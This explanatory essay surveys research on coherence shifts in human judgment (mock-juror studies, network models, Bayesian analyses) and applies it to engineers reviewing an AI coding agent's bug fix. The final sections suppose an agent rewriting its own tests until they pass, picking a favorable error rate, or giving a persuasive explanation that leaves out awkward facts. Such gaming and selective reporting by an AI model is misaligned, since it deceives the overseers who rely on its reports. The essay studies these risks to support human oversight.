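Speech is therefore the cleaner test. Scores on speech moved toward the verdict in Holyoak and Simon's experiment, so the shift does not depend on a change of wording. The shift was less consistent later, in the last experiment by Simon, Pham and colleagues, where the speech scores of students who sided with Smith did not move.

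Context can change a rating even if the wording stays the same. In *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, Read, Snow and Simon (2003) first asked people about Wendy, who had identified a man as the person who left flowers on a colleague's desk. Later the same people read about a murder, in which a technician identified the defendant as the man hurrying out of a bookkeeper's office. Both times, they rated how likely it was, given the identification, that the witness had the right man. The two items are alike in structure, but a person might reasonably hold a witness to a higher standard in a murder trial than in a story about flowers.

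A rating given in isolation is not necessarily the correct value of a piece of evidence, so moving away from it isn't automatically a mistake. The movement is suspicious when people who have read the same case move in opposite directions, even on points that the rest of the case does not affect. To detect a shift in the engineer with the payments bug, someone would need to compare that engineer's ratings with those of others who had the same facts but were moving toward rejection.

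Two other checks support the basic finding. Simon, Pham and colleagues had 25 students answer the isolated questions twice without ever seeing the case, and their answers did not become more coherent, so repeating the questions is not enough to produce the effect. Holyoak and Simon also repeated their experiment with a week between the isolated ratings and the case. This version had 19 participants, all volunteers from a psychology course, and dropped the dispute over the company rule. The nine who decided for Quest and the ten who decided for Smith started out almost level, at −0.34 and −0.30, and finished at 0.94 and −1.03. The sample is tiny, but an initial difference in overall support cannot explain this result.

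### More people and a stricter design

Most of these participants were students at one university, and many had read the same libel case. Read and colleagues instead recruited adults through a website. The murder case had 334 participants with an average age of 34, and about 36% voted to convict. Their ratings of the evidence moved apart according to their verdicts, much as the students' had.

The other study in that paper found a similar shift in a decision unrelated to law. In it, 183 people imagined that they were friends of a dating couple and decided whether to spend $50 on an engagement gift. Their ratings of the facts about the relationship moved toward their decision. The researchers told some participants that the task would measure their social intelligence, hoping this would make them think harder and so strengthen the shift, but it made no difference to the shift's size.

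*It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) raises other objections to the earlier legal experiments. Participants rated lawyers' arguments rather than evidence, and each type of argument always favored the same side. Someone who cared a lot about motive would therefore be drawn to whichever side had the better argument about motive, and might appear to have undergone a coherence shift. The arguments also came in a fixed order within each side's case.

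Carbone's own experiment dealt with these problems by giving 306 mock jurors different versions of a murder case. Each juror read six pieces of evidence, of which a random three pointed to guilt and the other three to innocence. For example, one juror might read that an eyewitness saw the defendant commit the crime, and another that the eyewitness saw somebody else do it. The order of the evidence also varied. The jurors still showed pronounced shifts toward the side they favored. After they stated a leaning, Carbone showed them two ambiguous items, the defendant's phone records and a questionable alibi. Their leanings biased how they rated these items, so the shift can affect new evidence as well as evidence people have already rated.

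This is the strongest replication of the basic effect in ordinary jurors, although the participants were again undergraduates. It also makes it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to the Quest case. The ambiguous items also suggest that if another customer complained an hour after the engineer had begun to favor approval, the engineer might see the new complaint as weak from the start.

### Hearing one side last

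*Coherence-based reasoning and order effects in legal judgments* (Engel, Timme and Glöckner, 2020) found that the side that goes last has an advantage. This contradicts the prediction that the first side should benefit because early evidence creates a leaning that affects how people judge later evidence. An earlier discussion paper, *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (2017), reported the same experiments. Its title refers to a difference between German courts, where the defense speaks last, and American ones, where the prosecution may.

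Their participants decided whether an employee named Hans had stolen money from a company safe. Everyone saw the same evidence, one item at a time, and could not go back. In the first study, 221 people saw either the incriminating evidence first or a balanced mixture. The second study, with 332 people, added a version in which the exonerating evidence came first.

The side whose evidence came last did better. In the second study, people who gave no opinion until the end put the probability that Hans was guilty at an average of 54% when the incriminating evidence came first, about 65% when the order was balanced and 69% when the evidence for Hans came first. Compared with the balanced order, the rate of guilty verdicts was roughly 10 percentage points lower when the incriminating evidence came first and almost 15 points higher when it came last. In the first study, the difference in verdicts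 could have been due to chance, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the results.

About half the participants also had to state a leaning halfway through. Of those who had seen only incriminating evidence, 60.5% leaned toward conviction, against 11.9% of those who had seen only evidence for Hans. Stating an early opinion did not commit people to it. By the end, the order had reversed, with predicted estimates of guilt of 53.3% for people who started with the incriminating evidence and 64.1% for those who started with the evidence for Hans. Engel and colleagues interpret this as people correcting for a one-sided start, but it could also mean that recent evidence counted for more.

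These results partly conflict with those of Qiao and Lagnado, who found no reliable order effect in people who judged whole sets of evidence. Engel and colleagues found one even in people who judged only once. Engel and colleagues had larger groups, so they were more likely to detect a modest effect, but the cases and procedures also differed.

Engel and colleagues found coherence shifts in both of their studies, and the shifts were about the same size whichever side was presented last. The shifts did not explain why the side presented last did better. A company that shows its reviewers the AI explanation first and the contrary facts last might therefore get somewhat more cautious decisions, but these studies give no reason to expect that the reviewers' ratings would shift less.

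The shifts were also fairly small, averaging 0.42 points toward the verdict in one study and 0.57 in the other, on the same scale from −5 to 5. The average shift in Holyoak and Simon's experiment works out to about 1.2 points, more than twice as much. The comparison is rough, because the case against Hans looked much stronger than Quest's case against Smith. Still, the later, larger studies give little reason to expect that strong evidence will come to look worthless. A shift of half a point per item matters most when the evidence is nearly balanced and all the items shift in the same direction.

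Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, cite evidence that the shift fades after some time. That would help someone who reviews an old approval, but an engineer usually approves a change soon after reading about it.

It is much less certain that professionals are equally susceptible. In a separate study, Carbone found no coherence shift among public defenders, the lawyers American courts provide for people who cannot afford one. Experience might protect them. But public defenders approach every case from the same side, which leaves less room for their views to diverge, so the result may not apply to people who could decide either way. In *The Coherence Effect*, Simon, Stenstrom and Read list financial auditing among the tasks in which researchers have found the shift, and auditing is closer to an overseer's job than defending a client or sitting on a jury.

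## A network model of the shift, with a worked example

The leading explanation of the coherence shift is constraint satisfaction, in which linked beliefs change one another until the whole set is stable. The idea comes from the cognitive consistency theories of the 1940s and 1950s, in which Fritz Heider, Leon Festinger and others argued that people change beliefs that clash. Those theories could only deal with two or three beliefs at a time. The philosopher Paul Thagard's computer program ECHO, first described in 1989, applied the idea to large sets of competing claims, and models of the coherence shift work in much the same way.

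### Beliefs as linked nodes

The psychologist Milton Rosenberg described such a system in 1968, before anyone could run one on a computer. Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, quote his image of beliefs as metal disks on a floor. Green strings connect beliefs that support each other and red strings connect beliefs that conflict, so lifting one disk lifts others with it.

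In the modern version, each belief is a node with an activation between −1 (firmly rejected) and 1 (firmly accepted). The strings become weighted links. A positive weight makes two nodes rise and fall together, while a negative weight makes one fall as the other rises.

The links work in both directions. If passing tests are a reason to approve a code change, then leaning toward approval also makes the tests look like better evidence. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) makes this symmetry the first principle of its theory. Another principle gives observations some credibility of their own, so ECHO sends each one a steady input from outside the network that guesses don't receive.

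The network then updates every node again and again. A node's net input is its outside input plus, for each link, the weight times the activation of the node at the other end. Decay is the share of its activation that a node loses at each update. The rule is:

- If the net input is positive: new activation = old × (1 − decay) + net input × (1 − old)
- If the net input is negative: new activation = old × (1 − decay) + net input × (old + 1)

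The last factor in each line shrinks as a node nears its limit, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. Updating stops when the activations no longer change. Thagard concedes that the network may never settle, since activation can keep circulating through it, but in his trials ECHO settled well when its positive links were weak compared with its negative ones.

### The payments bug in numbers

The model represents the engineer's decision with six nodes, one for each of the four facts and one for each of the two verdicts. The passing tests and the lower error rate favor "approve", and the customer's complaint and the second code path favor "reject". Each fact receives an outside input of 0.1 and has a link of 0.2 to the verdict it favors. The verdicts are linked to each other at −0.3, decay is 0.1, and all nodes start at 0 and update together. These weights are illustrative, and nobody has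 measured them in an engineer.

A fact with no link to a verdict would settle at 0.50, where the outside input replaces what decay removes. This is the network's equivalent of an isolated rating. With the links in place but no explanation, all four facts settle near 0.67 and both verdicts near 0.53. The verdicts stay tied because the evidence is perfectly balanced.

Now suppose that the agent's explanation adds an input of 0.1 to "approve" and does nothing else. After the first update, "approve" and all four facts stand at 0.10 and "reject" is still at 0. The second update works like this:

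- **Each favorable fact:** net input 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12, so the new activation is 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.90 = 0.198
- **Each contrary fact:** net input 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.10, so the new activation is 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.180
- **"Approve":** net input 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0 = 0.14, so the new activation is 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.90 = 0.216
- **"Reject":** net input 2 × 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.01, so the new activation is 0.010

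The facts have already begun to separate, although the explanation has not touched any of them. The same arithmetic gives the rest:

| Update | Favorable facts | Contrary facts | "Approve" | "Reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.78 | −0.17 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.84 | −0.49 |
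| Settled | 0.73 | −0.38 | 0.86 | −0.80 |

The contrary facts gain strength for the first ten updates because their outside input is still raising them. By then "reject" has turned negative, and it pulls them down until they are negative too, shortly before the thirtieth update.

Simon and Read measure the coherence of such a state by multiplying the two activations in each linked pair by the weight of their link, then adding up the results. The undecided network scores 0.20, and the one that has settled on "approve" scores 0.58. The second state is nearly three times as coherent, although the engineer has learned nothing new about any of the four facts.

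### What the network predicts for an overseer

Once the network has settled, the contrary facts are 1.05 lower than they would be without the explanation, while the favorable facts are only 0.06 higher. After four updates, the favorable facts have changed more. Every fact would stand at 0.31 without an explanation, and the explanation has raised the favorable facts by 0.07 and lowered the contrary ones by less than 0.02. If real overseers behave like this, a researcher who asks for ratings too soon will mostly see higher ratings for the favorable facts and miss the later drop in the contrary ones.

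The values of facts that the explanation never mentions also change. The agent's explanation doesn't discuss the second code path and has no link to it in the network, yet that path's value ends up as low as the complaint's. A fact with equal links to both verdicts would stay close to its isolated value, because the two pulls nearly cancel. The value of weak evidence should change more than that of strong evidence. With "reject" held at −0.80, a contrary fact with twice the outside input would fall from 0.67 in isolation to 0.29, a much smaller drop than the one from 0.50 to −0.38 with the original input.

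These last two predictions have some early support. In *Cognitive and Cue-Related Determinants for the Existence and Strength of Coherence Shifts*, Scharf, Forst and colleagues derived them from a simulation of a similar network and tested them on people choosing vacation spots from the forecasts of several weather apps. In their preliminary results, people's ratings of an app stayed the same when its forecast did not distinguish between the options, and ratings shifted more for apps that people trusted less at the start.

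A small early input from the explanation can decide which verdict the network reaches, but it hardly affects how far the facts then move. If the input stops after one update, all four facts return to 0.67. If it lasts for two updates, the network settles on approval without further input, and the facts again finish at 0.73 and −0.38.

Brownstein, Read and Simon (2004), in *Coherence in Perceptions of a Romantic Relationship*, found much the same pattern in people. They asked participants to predict whether a couple would get engaged or break up, and told some of them beforehand to imagine that they favored one outcome. Of those told to favor an engagement, 65.4% predicted one, against 40.8% of those told to favor a breakup. But this prior preference did not strengthen the coherence shift. Another result is harder to fit to the network. No shift occurred when participants read which decision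 they had supposedly made instead of deciding for themselves. This conflicts with the study by Simon, Snow and Read in which an assigned verdict did change how people evaluated the evidence. Overseers make their own decisions, so the conflict matters less for oversight than for the theory.

The explanation's effect also depends on when the engineer reads it. An engineer might consider the facts first, remain undecided with all four at 0.67, and only then read the explanation. If its input lasts, the network still ends with the favorable facts at 0.73 and the contrary ones at −0.38. But if the network has already settled on "reject", the same input leaves the contrary facts at 0.73 and raises the favorable ones only from −0.38 to −0.32. Simon and Read likewise expect information to count for less once a person is well on the way to a conclusion. In this model, then, reading the facts first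 protects overseers only if they reach a view before they read the explanation.

Simon and Read also propose, as an untested hypothesis, that a wrong conclusion is more likely to prevail if it is presented as a story or if the information behind it is fluent. A story would add links between nodes, and fluency would probably act as extra input to whatever the fluent text supports. In the worked example, the explanation adds no links or extra input to the facts. A real explanation ties the passing tests directly to the repair, so it could have a larger effect.

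### What the modeler gets to choose

The modeler's choice of weights, decay and links largely determines the size of the shift. On the scale from −5 to 5 that the legal experiments used, the facts in the worked example move an average of 2.8 points from their isolated values toward the verdict. People moved about 1.2 points in Holyoak and Simon's experiment and about half a point in those of Engel and colleagues, so these weights make the shift far too large. If the links between facts and verdicts have weights of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the network still settles on approval, with the favorable facts at 0.64 and the contrary ones at 0.26. The average shift is then about one point, and the engineer still counts the complaint as evidence. The model therefore predicts the direction of the shift, but it predicts the size only if somebody fixes the weights in advance.

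In their own simulation of the libel case, Holyoak and Simon assumed the links that a typical student would form, and made the student dislike internet regulation very slightly more than anything else. From that difference, the network settled firmly on a verdict for Smith, with an activation of 0.92, and accepted all of Smith's arguments. Because its updating was partly random, other runs could end with the opposite verdict. Holyoak and Simon presented the simulation only as proof that such a process can produce the pattern, and did not try to match the size of the students' shifts.

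Simon and Read report a closer comparison, based on a case about a student accused of cheating. Their model's activations correlated at 0.68 with participants' average ratings. That is a respectable fit, but the comparison tests a particular set of links as well as the general theory.

The network cannot represent some changes, whatever its weights. Its links stay fixed while the activations change, so the engineer can come to doubt the complaint but cannot fully accept it and decide that it has no bearing on the fix. Real overseers surely do the second quite often, for instance by deciding that the customer saw only a temporary card hold. Hagmayer and Kostopoulou raise a related objection in *A Probabilistic Constraint Satisfaction Model of Information Distortion in Diagnostic Reasoning*. They argue that existing network models can explain coherence shifts but not why people who favor one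 diagnosis misjudge how informative later evidence is. They propose a probabilistic version instead.

### One-way rivals

In a one-way account, the facts influence the verdict, but the verdict never changes how the facts are judged. In anchoring and adjustment, for example, the explanation sets the engineer's starting estimate. The engineer may well adjust too little and approve a bad change, but the complaint would look exactly as strong as it did before.

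If the links from verdicts back to facts are removed from the worked network and everything else stays the same, "approve" still wins, at 0.79 against −0.27, but all four facts stay at 0.50, their value in isolation.

Bayes' rule, in its simplest form, also leaves the weight of each fact unchanged. Suppose each favorable fact doubles the odds that the fix works and each contrary fact halves them, so that the four together leave the odds even. An explanation that doubles the odds raises the engineer's confidence to 67%. If the agent then admits that it wrote the explanation for a different change, the engineer should disregard it and return to 50%. The two-way network, once settled, would stay at "approve" even after the explanation's input was removed. A researcher could test this by withdrawing an explanation after people have read it and asking them to rate the facts again. More elaborate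 Bayesian models can let one fact properly change the weight of another, so a shift in ratings does not rule out all probabilistic reasoning.

*Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks* (Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler, 2008) tested the network against one-way rules in simple choices, such as using several weather forecasts to choose between two vacation spots. One such rule, "take the best", is to find the most reliable forecast that distinguishes between the two places and ignore the rest. Like the other simple rules the paper discusses, it has no step in which people revise their judgment of how reliable a forecast is. But people did revise these judgments, in the direction of coherence that the network predicts. The rule may still describe how some people choose, but it cannot fully explain how their view of the evidence changes.

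In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people choose between pairs of stocks on the advice of four experts whose past accuracy they knew. They told some people to decide quickly and intuitively, and others to take their time and reflect. In both groups, the network model fitted most people better than "take the best" and two rules that add up the experts' opinions. Reflection made the choices more accurate but did not push people toward step-by-step rules. The comparison used choices, decision times and confidence, so it supports the network as a model of deciding but does not directly test whether people re-rated the experts. Scharf and colleagues did collect such ratings, and in their preliminary results, instructions to deliberate made no difference to the shift.

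## How the shift spreads to other beliefs, and when that is justified

In the example network, the second code path lost value although the agent's explanation never mentioned it. Holyoak and Simon looked for the same kind of spread in people. In the third experiment of their libel study, they changed one fact about the defendant and checked which of the students' other judgments changed. Some of this spread is good reasoning, even though it can look irrational, and an overseer needs a way to tell which changes are justified.

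### One change to Smith's past

Sixty-four students read one of two versions of the Quest case, which differed only in Smith's past. In one version he had a history of constructive criticism of companies he invested in, and in the other he had a history of harming and libeling them. Of the six disputed points, Smith's past bears most directly on his motive for posting the message.

The students then judged a second case, in which employees of Infoscience, a company that ran an online bulletin board, wanted a larger bonus. Under their contract, the bonus depended partly on what similar firms nearby paid and partly on how much of the profit came from the employees' efforts. One side compared Infoscience to the local newspaper and the other compared it to the local telephone company. The two cases had little in common besides this choice of analogy. The researchers varied which side used which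 analogy, so a general liking for companies could not explain a link between the two verdicts. The sides also disagreed about whether the employees or a new computer system deserved the credit for the profits, a question unrelated to the analogy.

| | Smith with a bad past | Smith with a good past | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts for Quest** | 78% | 28% | Yes |
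| **Support for Quest on motive** | 1.83 | −2.75 | Yes |
| **Support for Quest on the other points, before the case** | −0.27 | 0.01 | No |
| **Support for Quest on the other points, after the verdict** | 0.93 | −0.71 | Yes |
| **Infoscience verdicts for the side citing the newspaper** | 66% | 50% | No |
| **Support for that side on who deserved the credit** | 0.20 | −0.48 | Yes, narrowly |

When the other points were tested separately instead of averaged, ratings of truth, cause and the company rule differed reliably between the two versions, although a clerical error left only 36 students in the analysis of the rule. Ratings of the analogy and of free speech moved in the same direction, but neither difference was statistically significant. Holyoak and Simon write in their discussion that students who read about the unscrupulous Smith became more supportive of regulating the internet, but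 their test of the speech ratings is too weak to establish that.

A history of libel is a fair reason to doubt that Smith's latest message was true, and perhaps to suspect that he broke the company's rule, but it is no reason to think that a bulletin board resembles a newspaper. The spread was clearest for the beliefs where it is easiest to justify, and least certain for those where it would most plainly be a mistake.

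Holyoak and Simon anticipated part of this objection and compared several statistical models of how the judgments depended on one another. In their preferred model, Smith's past directly affected only the rating of motive, and the other ratings changed through the verdict. In the rival models, his past changed how credible he seemed, which directly affected several ratings. The preferred model scored 0.98 on an index of fit where values above 0.90 usually count as good, while the best rival scored 0.85. But the preferred model scored only 0.90 before the researchers added a link between truth and cause based on the data. The sample of 64 students was also very small for such a comparison, so credibility remains a plausible explanation for some of the spread.

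The evidence that the shift spread to the second case is even weaker. Students who judged only the Infoscience case sided with the newspaper analogy 63% of the time, close to the 66% among those who had read about the unscrupulous Smith. The two groups did differ in their ratings of who earned the profits, which is surprising because the profits belonged to a company other than Smith's. However, the difference barely reached significance, and the estimated effect along the whole chain of judgments was only 0.04 standard deviations. The two analogy ratings were much more strongly linked, with a correlation of 0.45. Students who had come to see the internet as a kind of newspaper tended to keep that view in the next case.

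Similarly, an engineer who reviews several changes in a row and accepts that repeated requests caused the double charges may be quicker to accept repeated requests as the cause of the next fault. That could be useful experience if the first diagnosis was right, but it carries the mistake into the next review if the diagnosis was wrong.

### Misremembering the earlier view

People whose ratings have shifted may not notice, because they also misremember what they thought before. Holyoak and Simon first saw this in the small version of their experiment that left a week between the isolated ratings and the case. A week after the case, they asked the students to write down their original ratings, and explicitly told them not to give their current opinions. Students who had decided for Smith remembered an average score of −1.32, but their real average had been −0.30. Those who had decided for Quest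 remembered theirs almost exactly. With only 18 students, the difference between the groups narrowly missed significance.

The third experiment repeated the memory test after about half an hour, with 63 students, and this time the result was reliable:

| | Original average | Remembered average |
|---|---|---|
| **Decided for Quest** | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| **Decided for Smith** | −0.34 | −0.81 |

Both groups remembered leaning further toward their eventual verdict than they had. Their remembered ratings correlated slightly more strongly with their current ratings (0.57) than with their original ratings (0.52). Some students had probably forgotten their answers and guessed from what they now believed. That is a sensible way to guess, but it keeps people from noticing that they have changed their minds.

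It would therefore be little use to ask the engineer, after approval, whether the agent's explanation made the customer's complaint look weaker. The engineer could honestly answer that the complaint had never looked very strong, and only a rating recorded before they read the explanation could show otherwise.

### Feelings and factual judgments

The libel experiments measured opinions about facts, law and policy. In *The Coherence Effect* (2015), Simon and colleagues tested whether feelings shift along with such opinions. Their participants were adults recruited online, most well past college age. In the first study, 178 people read about a couple and judged whether the woman, Jenny, was committed to the man, Mark. Those who decided she was not committed also liked her less, felt angrier with her and sorrier for Mark, and were less keen for the couple to stay together. These results are only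 correlations, so in the next studies the researchers changed one element and looked for effects on the others.

One of these studies gave 538 participants a murder case in which the eyewitness was either "absolutely certain" or "not certain at all". With the certain witness, 60.9% of participants voted to convict, compared with 34.6% with the uncertain one. Participants who read the certain version also felt more anger and less sympathy toward the defendant, Jason Wells, but no more fear or sadness, so the difference wasn't just a general bad mood. Their support for the other incriminating facts was 0.84 points higher on a scale from −5 to 5, and their support for the exonerating facts was 0.86 points lower. The witness's certainty accounted for only about 3% of the variation in each of these ratings, so it had a minor influence on how people saw the other evidence, despite its large effect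 on the verdict.

The reverse test started by evoking sympathy. Participants decided whether a college student, Debbie Miller, had cheated on an exam, and half of them learned that a speeding driver, probably drunk, had killed her younger brother a few months earlier. Of those who read about the brother, 29.8% decided that she had cheated, compared with 48.1% of the others. Those who read about him also interpreted ambiguous facts more favorably to her. For example, Debbie had crouched over her papers, which she could have done to hide her notes or because of an old back injury.

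The true effect is probably smaller than these percentages suggest. Simon and colleagues left out 47 people who had read about the brother, nearly all because they said that a tragedy makes a person more likely to cheat. The researchers' reason was that these people could have treated the death as evidence of guilt. But the exclusion removed people from only one side of the comparison, and 61.7% of them had found Debbie guilty. With them included, the share who found her guilty after reading about the brother is about 36%, the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 12, and the difference in the ratings of the incriminating facts is no longer significant. These people also answered the question about tragedy after giving their verdict, so some may have adopted the belief because it suited that verdict.

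Even the smaller gap suggests that sympathy can affect a judgment of fact. Simon and colleagues report a similar spread in a fourth study, in which they changed which side participants wanted to win. Nobody in these studies was judging an AI system, but an engineer can come to like a coding agent that is polite, fast and ready to apologize. If the results carry over, that liking could make a complaint about the agent's work seem less serious.

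### Ratings of AI answers that run together

Raters of AI answers often have to score each quality separately. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* traces the main worry about such scores to Edward Thorndike's 1920 work.

In the halo effect, as this 2024 paper describes it, an overall impression influences ratings of individual qualities, even when there is good evidence that the qualities are independent. Simon and Read include it among the biases that coherence can explain.

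Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report something like this spread in *Plausibility as Failure*. Three academic researchers scored answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. They frequently conflated criteria that the form separated, including correctness, relevance, bias, consistency and groundedness (whether sources support the answer). As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and judged some well-written wrong answers credible.

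One of the chatbots' answers shows why raters need to mark each criterion separately. When asked about a summit on AI and democracy that had never taken place, Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible references. The references covered the summit's supposed topics but not the summit itself. A rater who let the quality of the references raise the mark for correctness would have approved an account of an invented event.

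This is weak evidence for a coherence shift. Three evaluators are too few to show how common the problem is, and nobody collected isolated ratings. The form may also have caused some of the confusion, because after the first round the researchers removed the names of the criteria and left only the questions. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), which used a larger set of ratings, gives some support to the broader worry. It compared raters' overall preference scores with their marks for specific errors, and found that the overall scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the size of that problem may have changed.

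A rater can be right to change the mark for one quality because of another, but only if the second quality is evidence about the first. For example, an answer that cites nonexistent sources is more likely to be false, so a rater who discovers the fake sources should lower the mark for correctness somewhat.

### Three norms and a Bayesian reply

Simon and Read propose three norms for judging when reasoning has gone wrong. *Justified backing* requires a conclusion to rest only on relevant considerations, each given its proper weight. Someone who lets sympathy for Debbie's loss change their judgment of whether she cheated breaks this norm. *Invariance* requires the rating of an item to stay the same unless something logically relevant to that item changes. *Directionality*, mentioned earlier, requires reasoning to run from evidence to conclusion.

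Simon and Read accept that these norms are informal and depend on context. For example, it is reasonable to guess that a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman, but biased to rely on the same generalization after learning that the two people came from groups of equal average height.

They consider the process behind coherence shifts useful on the whole, and expect it to cause errors mainly when a belief or a link in the network is wrong or has too much weight. To support this view, they cite work in which simple networks produced answers close to those of rational calculation. But they give no count to support their claim that most human reasoning meets the norms. The experiments can't settle it either, because researchers deliberately chose cases in which the evidence was ambiguous and nearly balanced.

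All three norms depend on what counts as relevant, and probability theory can make that more precise. Trpin and Justin's *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* uses a textbook example in which either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn, and the sprinkler is usually off on cloudy days. The sprinkler has a 30% chance of being on, and wet grass raises that to 43%. For someone who already knows that it has rained, the chance starts at 18%, and wet grass raises it only to 19%. Wet grass is then almost no evidence about the sprinkler, because the rain already explains it.

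By this Bayesian reasoning, not every change in a rating is a bias. If the payment company confirms that the customer's second charge was a temporary card hold, the hold explains the complaint, just as rain explains wet grass, so the engineer should give the complaint much less weight.

A person can also be right to rate a piece of evidence as more likely to be true even though its weight hasn't changed. As other evidence of a defendant's guilt builds up, it becomes more probable that the eyewitness who identified him was right, but the identification adds no more to the case than before. Many questions in coherence experiments don't separate how likely the evidence is to be true from how much it adds to the case. In the murder study by Read, Snow and Simon, for instance, participants rated how likely it was that the witness had the right man, and some movement in that rating could be sound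 reasoning.

The Jason Wells case contains a cleaner question. Wells claimed to have been at a swim meet about 40 minutes after the crime, and participants rated how unlikely it was that he could have arrived in time *if* he had committed it. An eyewitness's certainty has no bearing on how long the drive takes. The published averages combine this rating with the rating of another exonerating fact, so they do not show how much this rating changed on its own.

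Simon and Read see no conflict between their theory and Bayesian models. They think Bayesian models describe the calculation that reasoning approximates, and coherence describes how networks of brain cells carry it out. That may be right, but an approximation can still count the same evidence twice. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the engineer's four facts cancel out and the explanation doubles the odds that the fix works, to give a probability of 67%. If the explanation also makes both contrary facts look worthless, without giving any information about them, they no longer offset the two favorable facts, each of which doubles the odds. The odds become eight to one, or 89%. The engineer has counted the explanation twice, once as evidence and again through its effect on the other evidence.

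### Three reports, or one report three times

Agreement among several sources can be very strong evidence for a claim, provided the sources are independent. Sources are independent if, for someone who already knows whether the claim is true, one source's report does not help predict another's. They may still agree often, but only because they are all responding to the same fact.

Suppose that the engineer starts with even odds that repeated requests caused the double charges, and then receives three reports that they did. Each report had a probability of 0.8 of appearing if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Each independent report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67:

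- **Three independent reports:** 2.67³ ≈ 19, so the odds are 19 to 1 and the probability is about 0.95
- **Three reports by one author, the second and third written to fit the first:** the odds are 2.67 to 1 and the probability is about 0.73

In the second case, only the first report is evidence, because the other two would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. If the author would also have written the first one either way, none of the three is evidence and the probability stays at 0.50.

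An engineer may not know whether three agreeing reports are independent or come from a single author. If the two seem equally likely beforehand, the probability that the claim is true after reading all three is about 0.80, much closer to the 0.73 for a single author than to the 0.95 for independent reports. If the claim is false, three independent reports would all support it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), while a single author would produce three such reports 30% of the time. Close agreement therefore makes a common author more likely if the claim is false, and even a moderate suspicion of one should remove much of the confidence that agreement seems to offer.

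The example also shows which change is justified and which is not. With three independent reports, the probability that the first one is right rises from 0.73 to 0.95 as the others arrive, so the engineer is correct to trust its conclusion more. But the first report still multiplies the odds by only 2.67. An engineer who treats it as a stronger report because the others agree, and then also counts the others in full, has counted the same agreement twice.

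### Coherence and truth

Some philosophers, notably Laurence BonJour, have held that belonging to a coherent system justifies a belief. Trpin and Justin cite later work by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and by Erik Olsson, that challenged this view by showing that coherence has only a limited connection to truth. The three reports illustrate the problem. One common measure of coherence, proposed by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that a set of statements are all true by the probability that they would all be true if they were unrelated. A value of 1 means that the statements are unrelated, and higher values mean more coherence.

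Each report in the example has an overall 0.55 probability of appearing. The coherence measure is about 1.6 for the three independent reports and 3.3 for the three by one author. The one-author set is about twice as coherent by this measure but supports the claim less, so a reader who took coherence as a sign of truth would prefer the weaker evidence.

People are still sometimes right to rely on coherence. In 2011, the OPERA physics experiment appeared to show particles called neutrinos traveling faster than light. The result was statistically strong, but many physicists doubted it because it conflicted with many other things they had good reason to believe. They were right, and the error was traced to a badly connected cable. Trpin and Justin compare this with the history of measuring the electron's charge. Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement was slightly off because he had used a wrong value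 for the viscosity of air. Later scientists often got better results but tended to dismiss them for disagreeing with Millikan's.

Trpin and Justin tested when such caution helps by simulating agents that learn the probabilities in the lawn example from batches of observations. Ordinary agents accept every batch, while coherence agents reject any batch that would make the picture of the world they consider most likely less coherent. The researchers scored each agent by the distance between its final probability distribution and the true one, using a standard measure on which zero is a perfect match.

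Filtering helped most when many observations contained random errors and the agents' starting beliefs were close to the truth. In that case, with 30% of the values flipped at random, coherence agents finished 0.59 closer to the truth than ordinary agents did. With few errors and poor starting beliefs, they finished about 0.08 further away. When some observations came from a source with a consistent bias, filtering almost never helped and usually did slight harm, at most 0.14.

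The benefit under random error seems to come mostly from stubbornness. An agent that starts out right and rejects most of a stream of bad data, for whatever reason, will stay right. Trpin and Justin also attribute the benefit to conservatism, and conclude that coherence has no authority of its own.

In Justin and Trpin, in *Coherentist Echo Chambers*, the same filter trapped agents in false beliefs.

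These agents worked in groups of ten and started with the beliefs of a misleading source. All their observations came from that source at first, but its share fell by one percentage point per round, so after round 100 they received only accurate information. Ordinary agents then formed accurate beliefs. The coherence agents, on average, barely improved over the next 200 rounds, because the truth looked less coherent to them than what they already believed. More communication within the group usually helped them, but not enough to make them give up the misleading beliefs.

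Justin and Trpin designed the misleading source to be more coherent than the truth and did not test a less coherent one. They also warn that such a simplified model shows only how people could become trapped, not that they do. Still, it is reasonable to assume that a misleading AI explanation would be more coherent than the truth, because an AI can leave out awkward facts, while the records of a real payment system usually contain a few that nobody has explained.

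### An explanation with one author

The agent's explanation of the payments bug makes linked claims about the checkout program, the payment company and the repair. These claims are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because they all come from one agent that was trying to give a connected account. A reviewer can still feel that they are three reasons to approve. A second explanation from the same model may add little, since whatever caused errors in the first could easily cause them again.

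The other evidence needs the same scrutiny. If the agent wrote the tests, it probably aimed them at the fault it believed it had found, and they may never run the second code path. They are still better evidence than more explanation, because a test can fail whatever its author believes, but this advantage shrinks if the agent kept rewriting the tests until they passed. The engineer should check where the error rate came from and whether the agent chose it over less favorable figures.

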